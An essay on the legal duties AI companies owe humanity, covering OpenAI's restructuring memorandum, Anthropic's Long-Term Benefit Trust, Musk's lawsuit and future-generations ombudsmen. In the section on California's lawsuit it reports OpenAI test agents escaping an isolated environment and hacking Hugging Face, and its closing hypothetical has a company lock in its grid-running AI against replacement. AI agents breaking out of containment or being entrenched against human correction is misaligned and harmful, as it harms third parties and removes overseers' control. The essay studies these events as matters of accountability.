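Under the statute, a disinterested director who fails to strike the required balance does not breach the duty of loyalty for the purposes of the rules on directors' personal liability, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. He also interviewed Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia. Curtis worries that this corporate form lets boards invoke several aims and report on their own success.

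Balancing is more useful to a director who already wants to do the right thing. If stockholders complain that she gave up $3 billion, she can answer that the law required her to consider other people. It does much less to restrain a director who would rather have the money.

### The memorandum with California

OpenAI's restructuring needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose it. This gave them leverage, and the California Attorney General (2025) used it to obtain a memorandum of understanding, dated 27 October, with OpenAI's nonprofit. Its main terms are these:

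| Clause | What OpenAI agreed |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, as long as it keeps its special Class N shares |
| 7 | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote for directors |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission |
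| 9 | The nonprofit's safety committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security |
| 11 | The committee may order precautions, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow |
| 17 | The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a serious weakening of its special shares, or a move out of California |
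| 24 | A court in San Francisco resolves disputes |

Clause 8 comes closest to a trustee's duty of loyalty. It relies on a rule that lets a company's certificate change how its board works, and it requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests on questions of safety or security. In the example of the $3 billion delay, OpenAI's directors could not count the loss to stockholders as a reason to release.

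The directors might still be able to consider the $3 billion as a means of serving the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director who feared a less careful rival, for example, could treat it as money for research that serves that mission. The clause also applies only if someone classifies the question as one of safety or security. A model that helps a stranger make a pathogen plainly raises such a question, but it is less clear that a lobbying campaign or a decision to keep users chatting for longer does. On other questions, the directors go back to balancing.

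Clause 11 lets the safety committee halt the release of a model that has passed every internal test, but does not require it to act at any particular level of risk. Halting a release is also the most severe measure in the clause, whereas some of the worst dangers in the previous section came from a small group using an unreleased model. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could probably intervene during development too, but the memorandum has no explicit provision for this.

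Under clause 5, the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". This is a stronger commitment than the charter's sentence about humanity, because it appears in a signed agreement and refers to duties that Delaware law already recognises. In clause 4, OpenAI also agreed to publish the charter, which describes the principles the company "will use" to carry out its mission. Publication makes the charter harder to abandon unnoticed, but does not clearly make every sentence in it a legal duty.

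The nonprofit's control may not be permanent, because clause 2 lets its board give up the special shares. Clause 19 gives the attorney general 21 days' notice of some such changes, but no veto. He could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and he reserved all his rights to object, but he would have to find grounds in general charity law. He and OpenAI can also end the memorandum at any time by written agreement.

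As a state official, the attorney general signed on behalf of the people of California, and several of the opening paragraphs concern jobs and tax revenue in the state. A later attorney general might have to choose between keeping OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and pressing a complaint that mainly benefits people abroad, who do not vote in California.

### Nine people on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed two finance executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. If nobody had left in the meantime, nine people then sat on both.

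Under clause 7, the company's directors need the Foundation's approval to sell a major asset, but the two boards have mostly the same members. These people owe their loyalty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but must balance it against stockholders' returns when they act for the company. The rule in *Keech* would not let a trustee act on both sides of such a deal. OpenAI's remedy, in clause 21, is to train the directors each year on which duties they owe to which board.

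OpenAI defends the overlap between the nonprofit's and the company's boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Two boards that knew different things might work against each other, and nonprofit directors who never attended company meetings might miss a danger. But Kolter attends those meetings as an observer without a vote and receives the same information as the company's directors. If that is enough for the person in charge of safety, it would presumably be enough for the nonprofit's other directors.

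In clause 14, OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more "current" director of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and safety committee. He is only an observer on the company's board. The Foundation therefore has a second director with no vote at the company, which seems to be the clause's purpose. His appointment may not satisfy the clause's literal wording, because he was not a director when the parties signed. It is not clear whether anyone who was a director then has since left the company's board and stayed on the Foundation's.

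Christiano brings some independence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". But he is one of two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, and the other nine can outvote them.

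### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic acknowledges that this legal form allows directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It created the trust to address this.

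The trust has five trustees, whom Anthropic intends to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a 2026 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous user loops. The trust owns a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

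When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the co-founders' company.

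The trust has a board majority only when the trustees have filled all four of its seats. In early October 2026 one was vacant, and loops notes that the certificate then in force allowed the chief executive, Amodei, to break a tie. He would therefore have decided any vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to lawyers who worked on its design (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They called this a "failsafe" for stockholders in case the trustees misuse their power, and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Investors who put in billions would reasonably want some protection against five people who choose their own replacements. But Anthropic has not published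 the trust agreement, so outsiders cannot check the terms.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the company's certificate, found that it protected the trust well against changes to the certificate, but that the separate trust agreement was the weak point. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust protects the mission much better against outside investors such as Amazon and Google than against the people who run the company. That might be reasonable while the founders care about safety more than their investors do, but humanity would have to rely on the founders continuing to care.

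The power to enforce the trust has a similar flaw. The critical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees elected directors who cared only about returns, humanity would lose, but those entitled to complain would be the company and its investors, who might be content. If the trustees instead elected directors who kept delaying profitable models, the investors would have a motive to complain and possibly the right to do so.

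Anthropic's filing also covers what happens after the founders leave. According to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), directors must follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit even if the Class T share passes to someone not bound by the mission. The duty to balance therefore remains, but nothing in this requirement ensures that those in charge will be inclined to balance in humanity's favour.

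On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident they were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise goes further than section 365 requires because it leaves no room to weigh stockholders' money against safety. But it is a chief executive's statement, and his successor could take a different view. Anthropic also warned investors in its filing that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That warning makes it harder for investors to complain when Anthropic puts safety first, but it gives the public no right to insist that it does.

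Other leading developers appear to have made no comparable legal promise. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to ordinary for-profit companies, which publish principles on responsible AI but can rewrite them. Elon Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in 2024.

### Can a director be loyal to two groups?

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed duties that would apply to digital companies whatever their founding documents contain. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he compared companies such as Facebook and Google to doctors and lawyers. Patients give their doctors private information, but they cannot easily judge the doctors' work or see how they use that information. Balkin thought users were in much the same position with companies that collect their data, so those companies should owe them duties of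 care, confidentiality and loyalty.

These duties would be lighter than a doctor's. A company could still make money from advertising but could not use its users' trust against them. He and Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gave the example of a map service that recommends a route as the best because it passes a restaurant that paid for the traffic.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, thought this could not work for the companies Balkin had in mind. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they pointed out that the directors of a Delaware company already owe fiduciary duties to its stockholders. Facebook made money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers. If a less addictive design were better for users but worse for revenue, its directors could not be loyal to both users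 and stockholders. Khan and Pozen also feared that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract legislators from breaking them up or restricting their business model.

Balkin replied in 2020 that directors serve stockholders only within the law, so they would not betray stockholders by obeying a law that required loyalty to users. This is convincing, but someone has to pass that law, and it has to put users first when interests conflict, or directors will still owe loyalty to both groups.

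The objection at first seems even stronger against a duty to humanity. A company can lose money by treating its users badly, because they pay it or attract advertisers. The farmer and the woman born in 2150 bring it no revenue.

Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both avoided the contradiction that Khan and Pozen described. Section 365 requires their directors to balance competing interests, so they do not have to put either stockholders or humanity first. Clause 8 of the memorandum ranks the mission above stockholders on one set of questions. A third approach gives the duty to people who have no stockholders to serve, such as Anthropic's trustees or the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. But the problem of divided loyalty returns when those people also sit on the company's board, as most of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors do.

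Khan and Pozen's argument therefore doesn't rule out every duty to humanity, only undivided loyalty to it from directors who must also serve stockholders, unless a binding rule sets whose interests come first. Their point about business models is harder to address by redrafting a company's legal documents. When Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023, its directors owed investors nothing, but the investors and staff still got what they wanted.

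### "Humanity" and the people not yet born

None of the published terms described here mentions future people. OpenAI's charter refers to "humanity" and benefit for "all", and the memorandum refers to the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries". Anthropic's phrase "long-term benefit" comes closest. A court could reasonably read it to include benefit to people not yet born, but it could also mean lasting benefit to people alive today, such as a cure that still works in forty years.

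Pennsylvania's voters avoided this doubt by writing "generations yet to come" into their constitution. Whether later generations count could decide a real case. In the hypothetical release of a model that prevents blindness, counting just one later generation reversed the answer. A director who left later generations out would have ignored most of the people at risk, but she could still say, with some support from the wording, that she had considered humanity.

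## Who has tried to enforce those promises, and with what result?

No court has yet decided whether an AI company broke a promise to humanity. Most attempts to get an answer concern OpenAI, which began as a charity and so gave outsiders more grounds for complaint than its rivals did.

### A donor who sued too late

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015. He gave it $38 million through an intermediary and left its board in 2018, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming they had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. He wanted a court to remove both men and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also wanted up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), or $150 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled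 On The Merits'*.

A donor usually cannot sue over how a charity uses a gift, because the money no longer belongs to the donor and the attorney general represents the public. However, California's statute for nonprofits formed in the state allows a charity's own directors and officers, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone whom the attorney general permits to sue in his name to sue over a breach of charitable trust. The Uniform Trust Code also lets the settlor of a charitable trust enforce it.

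Musk was no longer a director, so he had to base his claim on his donations. He argued in effect that he had given the money on agreed terms. That would make him something like a settlor, which a trust for humanity otherwise lacks. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had donated without conditions. Even if Musk was right, he could have set terms only for his own donations, and other people supplied nearly all the money used to build OpenAI's systems.

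After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was not bound by their advisory verdict, but she accepted it and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, generally counted from when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. He sued in August 2024, so his main claim was too late if he should have known of it before August 2021. He said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI answered that he had been close enough to the company to know much earlier, and it had created its for-profit arm openly in 2019.

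The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder reported. Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. His company xAI has taken a separate case against OpenAI to the same court, over trade secrets about data centres.

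Time limits on lawsuits work badly when a company moves away from a promise in stages, though there are good reasons to have them, since witnesses forget and people need to know where they stand. A donor who had sued in 2019 would have heard that the cap on investors' returns still protected humanity's share. By the time OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, the donor's three years to sue over the earlier steps had run out. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so Musk's defeat doesn't settle the matter for the state, although an attorney general who negotiated the 2025 restructuring would find it awkward to challenge that deal now.

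Musk was also a rival of OpenAI, having founded xAI in 2023. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused Musk's request to join his lawsuit. According to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), Bonta's office thought Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public and seemed to want the charity's assets for his own purposes. Musk's lawyer said the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same.

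The birdwatchers who sued over Mono Lake also had their own motives, but a competitor's motives are harder to trust. Suing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is expensive, though, and a competitor may be one of the few private parties willing to pay for it.

### People who could only ask

Most people who objected to OpenAI's plans had never given it money. They could not sue, so they wrote to the officials who could.

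In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that this would let it raise the necessary capital "with conventional terms". Under that plan the nonprofit would have kept a stake in the company but lost control of it.

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of charities that included the San Francisco Foundation petitioned Bonta to investigate and sue. It wanted him to do the following:

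- halt the restructuring until he had dealt with the alleged abuse of charitable assets;
- make sure that someone accounted for the assets' full value;
- have the assets moved to one or more nonprofits with genuinely independent boards.

Former OpenAI employees published an open letter later that month, which the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and others also signed. Fortune reported that the signatories warned that removing the nonprofit's control would remove important safeguards. Twelve former employees had also asked the judge in Musk's case to hear their views, but this would only have let them comment on his claims, not bring their own.

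In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) defended the revised plan in a letter to Bonta on 15 May, calling its charitable mission "its North Star". Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, kept negotiating until October, when OpenAI signed the memorandum with California. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his investigation had lasted a year and a half. He claimed to have secured the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety, and a commitment from OpenAI to stay in California.

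The former employees got much of what they wanted, since the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. The charities got less, since the restructuring went ahead and the assets stayed with a foundation whose directors almost all sat on the company's board. The news site CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would keep the foundation independent and got no reply, according to LAist. We can't tell from the size of the foundation's stake alone whether the nonprofit received full value for what it gave up.

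In a later letter, which the Economic Security Project published as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, the coalition asked Bonta to get an independent valuation and check whether OpenAI was keeping to the memorandum. It has also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract to buy computing equipment from Cerebras, a chip company. Russell, a reporter for The Sacramento Bee, writes that the coalition sees the deal as evidence of self-dealing by OpenAI's leaders.

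Nobody has proved that allegation. If one of the people who approved the contract had a stake in Cerebras, the strict rule in *Keech* would require him to account for any profit, even if OpenAI paid a fair price. But the coalition cannot take the question to court itself, so it depends on Bonta, who has to decide whether to reopen a deal he has publicly described as a success.

### California sues over a hack

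In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in what it thought was an isolated environment. AI agents running on those models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot".

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed protections while testing them, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

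According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has tested any of the state's allegations.

The complaint's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

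Neither claim is for breach of the charitable trust or the 2025 memorandum, and the complaint's introduction doesn't mention either. A claim about unlawful practices could in principle rest on a breach of charity law, but the introduction holds OpenAI to an ordinary standard, arguing that AI companies must develop their models safely "like any business".

That was probably a sensible choice. Bonta can try to prove that OpenAI misled the public by comparing what it said about its testing with what it did, but to prove that it failed humanity he would first have to persuade a judge that it owed humanity something definite. The Banabans likewise lost their claim that the Crown owed them duties as a trustee, but won their claim under a contract to plant trees. The Florida Attorney General also relied on consumer law and nuisance when he sued the same two defendants in June 2026.

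Consumer law can therefore give a company's public promises some legal force even when nobody has a right to make the company keep them. But it prohibits deception, so a company can avoid liability by promising less. If OpenAI had never claimed to test its models under strict control, it could not have misled anyone about that. Nuisance law avoids this weakness because liability depends on the danger, not on what the company said.

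The memorandum might not have prevented the attack anyway, since its most specific safety power covers releases and these agents escaped during testing. But Bonta could reasonably ask what the nonprofit's safety committee knew about the earlier escapes.

### What a judge could order

California wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

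The size of the penalties depends on how a judge counts violations. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible amount for a company that investors valued at $852 billion earlier in the year. If the judge instead counted each of a million users whom OpenAI had misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Some of that would come from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity whose assets Bonta is supposed to protect.

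If a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to test its models securely, the order would matter more than the money. It would also protect people far beyond California, including Australians, although the state sued only in the name of its own people. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models got into Australian government websites.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Other laboratories may have identified the same problem, but that is a weak defence, because a company doesn't escape liability for harm just because its competitors cause the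 same harm.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, even a state official with legal powers to demand documents could not get a proper account of what happened, and a member of the public could not get one either. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) shows Bonta still arguing his case in a newsletter six days after filing the lawsuit. No court had ruled on it by then.

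### Stockholders with enough shares

Delaware lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors who fail to balance interests as section 365 requires. Under section 367, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

The difference is large for AI companies. Before any listing, and at a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI stockholders would need to hold about $17 billion of its shares to bring such a claim. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft hold far more than that, but few others do. The foundation could also replace the company's directors instead of suing them.

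Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion when it listed, so a 2% stake would cost $40 billion. Because the company is listed, however, stockholders need only $2 million of stock to sue, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price. A charity or a few wealthy people who care more about Anthropic's mission than its share price could afford that.

Stockholders who sue would still face section 365's lenient standard for directors. Winning might also lower the value of their own shares, for example if a court made the company delay a profitable model. That risk probably deters most investors from suing. Apparently no stockholder has yet taken such a claim to a judgment that would help later claimants.

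### Did the threat of enforcement work?

| Who complained | Did anyone decide whether there was a breach? | Could they go to court? | What they obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | No | Yes, but too late | Nothing |
| Former employees and charities | No | No | Some of what they asked for, through officials |
| Attorneys general, 2025 | No | Yes, but they negotiated | Nonprofit control and the memorandum |
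| California, 2026 | Not yet | Yes | Nothing yet |
| Stockholders | Apparently not | Yes, with enough shares | Nothing |

A defender of the present system would say that court judgments are a poor measure of enforcement, because most disputes settle when both sides can guess what a court might do. OpenAI had not lost a case when it gave up its plan to free the company from the nonprofit's control. It said at the time that it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

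This is a good reply, and the 2025 negotiations achieved more than anything else in the table. It is hard to say how much the attorneys general contributed, since OpenAI also faced Musk's lawsuit and much public criticism. But they could have delayed the restructuring for years by going to court, and OpenAI needed to finish sooner because SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had the right to cut its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

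The officials' power therefore came partly from OpenAI's timetable. It lasted as long as OpenAI needed something from them, and they used it to bargain over the terms of one transaction. The charities that had petitioned them could not vote on those terms or reject the deal. Bonta could also trade one public interest against another, and one of the three gains he announced was that a valuable employer would stay in his state.

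By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had its new structure, so delay now helped the company rather than Bonta. He wanted information about the escaped agents and, by his account, OpenAI could keep him waiting for it. He then had to go to a judge, which he had avoided doing in 2025.

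## Who could enforce these duties for people not yet born?

Nobody has the job of suing on behalf of the people who will live in California in 2150, although the state's attorney general sued OpenAI on behalf of those who live there today. Lawyers and legislators have tried several ways to create such a job, and the oldest comes from disputes over family money.

### A representative for the unborn heir

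Suppose the son in the example of the grandmother's fund has two adult children, and all three agree to break up the fund now and share the money. The capital is meant for whichever of his children survive him, and he could still have a third. The trustee cannot ask that child for consent, but a court can appoint a representative, usually a lawyer, to examine the deal and argue for the child. That representative might insist that the family buy insurance that pays out if another child is born.

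In England, a judge also has to approve the deal on the unborn child's behalf, and can generally do so only if the child would benefit. Judges sometimes refuse even when every adult in the family agrees. In *Re Weston's Settlements* (1969), a family wanted to move its trusts to Jersey, which would have saved a lot of tax. The Court of Appeal refused because it thought the children would gain more from growing up in England.

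American courts do not always require a special representative for unborn people. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a living person can represent an unborn one if the two have substantially the same interest in the dispute and no conflict of interest. The children in *Oposa v Factoran* were in roughly that position, since they and later generations all needed the forests. But this does not work when the living want to use up something that later generations will need.

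A representative of this kind also depends on someone else starting a case. In an ordinary trust case, she can read the trust deed to find out what her client is owed, but no deed sets out what the people of 2150 are owed.

### An enforcer named in the deed

The Bishop of Durham's trust failed because nobody could hold him to it. Jersey, the Cayman Islands and some other offshore jurisdictions have since avoided this problem by allowing a trust for a non-charitable purpose as long as it has an enforcer, who has the right to sue the trustee. In Jersey, the trustee cannot also be the enforcer. In the Cayman Islands, people who benefit from such a trust cannot sue unless they are also enforcers.

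An AI company could put a special share, with the power to block certain decisions, into a trust whose purpose is to make sure later governments can replace the company's AI system. The trust deed could name a panel of retired judges to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is already a purpose trust under Delaware law. The company and its stockholders can enforce that trust, but they have a stake in the returns, which the judges would not.

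The weakness is that the company chooses the enforcer and writes the purpose. It could pick a friend who never asks to see the accounts, and a company that doesn't want an enforcer doesn't have to create the trust. A public office avoids this because legislators can impose it on companies that object.

### Israel's power to make parliament wait

In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, Weiss suggests an ombudsperson for future generations who could intervene in court cases, investigate complaints and give warnings. Several countries have tried something similar.

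Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The statute, translated in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), required officials to send every bill to the commissioner. If he thought a bill mattered to future generations, he could give an opinion, and a summary of his opinion went to the full parliament with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries and other state bodies, though a minister could withhold them on grounds such as national security.

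The strongest power of Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations came from a procedural rule. Committee chairs had to give him reasonable time to collect data and prepare his opinion, so he could delay a bill. Krajnyák (2023) writes in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman* that he claimed this right even when the Knesset faced a legal deadline, which gave him an informal veto. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes the first commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, as saying that he used the power rarely and only behind the scenes, because delays made enemies on all sides. The threat of delay was probably enough to give him influence.

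Shoham's former deputy credits the commission with part of a coastal law whose first section treats the coast as the property of the public and future generations. Shoham's term ended in 2006, and the Speaker did not appoint a successor. In 2007 the Knesset abolished the commission. Knesset members objected to the cost and felt that it had too much authority to interfere in their work, and one complained that it was "depriving us of our role".

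### Hungary's right to sue

Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, who started work in 2008, could act against private companies as well as the state. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) explains that the Commissioner could enter premises and read documents without a court's permission. He could call on anyone harming the environment to stop, and if their answer did not satisfy him, he could ask a court to suspend the activity. He could also challenge official environmental decisions in court.

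By the end of 2009 the office had received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and finished 97. It found improprieties in 26 cases. In one, a district of Budapest planned to allow denser building beside a crowded motorway, where noise and air pollution already exceeded the legal limits. The commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, objected, and the district dropped the plan and ordered an impact assessment. He also made recommendations about a power plant near the vineyards of a World Heritage site in Szerencs, but the responsible authority rejected them and a court sided with the authority. Tóth Ambrusné was a legal adviser in Fülöp's office, so her favourable view of its work is not independent, though she also reports its defeats.

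A law that took effect with a new constitution in January 2012 merged the office into that of a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The ombudsman for future generations became one of the Commissioner's two deputies. He lost the power to take polluters to court, and he has to ask the Commissioner to bring cases to the Constitutional Court.

Fülöp had challenged the merger in the Constitutional Court. But the merger made the new commissioner his legal successor in the case, which left Fülöp with no power of his own to defend his post. The new commissioner did not want to continue the case, so the court rejected the challenge. Fülöp resigned in 2012, according to AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page from the merged office.

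The government's reason for the merger is less clear. Krajnyák found no explanation in the official memorandum. Some Hungarian lawyers thought separate ombudsmen would interpret the law differently and come into conflict. The merger also absorbed the ombudsmen for civil rights and national minorities, so it was not aimed only at Fülöp. He also had not often used his power to sue, partly because it seemed to duplicate the work of environmental officials.

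The deputy still has influence when someone more powerful takes up his arguments. In 2018 Hungary's president used them to challenge a law that would have allowed unlimited drilling and use of groundwater wells, and the Constitutional Court found the law unconstitutional.

### Wales's power to ask for reasons

The Welsh commissioner has lasted longer, with weaker powers. Section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* lets the commissioner review how a public body is meeting its duties under the Act and recommend changes. The body must publish a reply and give reasons if it rejects a recommendation.

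The commissioner can't veto a decision or sue over it. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) quotes someone closely involved with the commissioner's work as saying that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening". Even so, the paper cites a survey in which this was the only working office of its kind with any hard powers.

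In the best-known case, the Welsh government planned to spend £1.4 billion on a 22.5-kilometre motorway around Newport, through wetlands rich in wildlife. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, called the plan incompatible with the Act, and the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in June 2019. Averchenkova and colleagues write that he publicly confirmed that the Act was important to his decision.

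But a professor giving evidence to a Welsh parliamentary committee pointed out that Drakeford's decision letter did not cite the Act as a reason, the Caerphilly Observer reported. Drakeford had relied on the cost and on his own view of the environmental damage. The professor wondered whether he had left the Act out to avoid a legal challenge to his reading of it. Howe was also dissatisfied, and arranged to meet officials because the case had exposed fundamental differences over what the Act meant, Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*. Howe's objection may well have helped to stop the road, but nobody can be sure that the road would have failed without it.

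Her successor, Derek Walker, told the committee that the Act has no specific enforcement mechanism. In its 2026 report the committee called for a formal review of the Act, which Walker welcomed. His deputy has defended the lack of sanctions, arguing that public bodies speak more honestly to someone who can't punish them. That is plausible for a council that wants help with its bus routes, but a company that is hiding something has little reason to be candid with anyone.

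The office with the least power to interrupt others has survived best, though three cases are weak evidence. Politicians seem to tolerate an official who asks them for reasons more easily than one who can delay them.

None of the three offices could do much about an AI company today. Israel's commissioner dealt with legislation and state bodies, and the Welsh one reviews public bodies. The original Hungarian ombudsman could take a private company to court, but only over the environment.

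### Finding out what an AI holder is doing

An enforcer for AI would first need information. Under an audit law, such as Illinois's SB 315, independent experts can check a company's conduct against a standard. How much this helps depends on the standard. If auditors only check whether a company has followed its own safety policy, they may have nothing to report about a plan the policy doesn't mention.

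Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see more, including unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to allow this. But the companies control that access unless a law or contract requires otherwise, and an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not be free to tell an enforcer what she has seen.

Six technology companies also signed a White House accord that month covering internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so an enforcer could publicise a breach but could not ask a court to remedy it. Legislators could make all these arrangements more useful by giving auditors and evaluators a legal right to report concerns to the enforcer, and by forbidding companies to delete the relevant logs.

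### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a company's AI system runs California's electricity grid, and the company's directors decide to make their control of it permanent. The state's grid operator will close its old control room in November. Soon afterwards, the directors plan to change the system so that nobody can alter or replace it without the company's digital keys. Electricity will stay cheap and reliable, so people alive now will have little reason to object.

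Customers will not notice the plan, and an auditor who tests whether the model can help someone make a weapon will probably miss it. An outside evaluator finds the new code in May. If her contract lets her report only to the company, the matter may end there. In this example, she has a legal right to tell the attorney general, and does.

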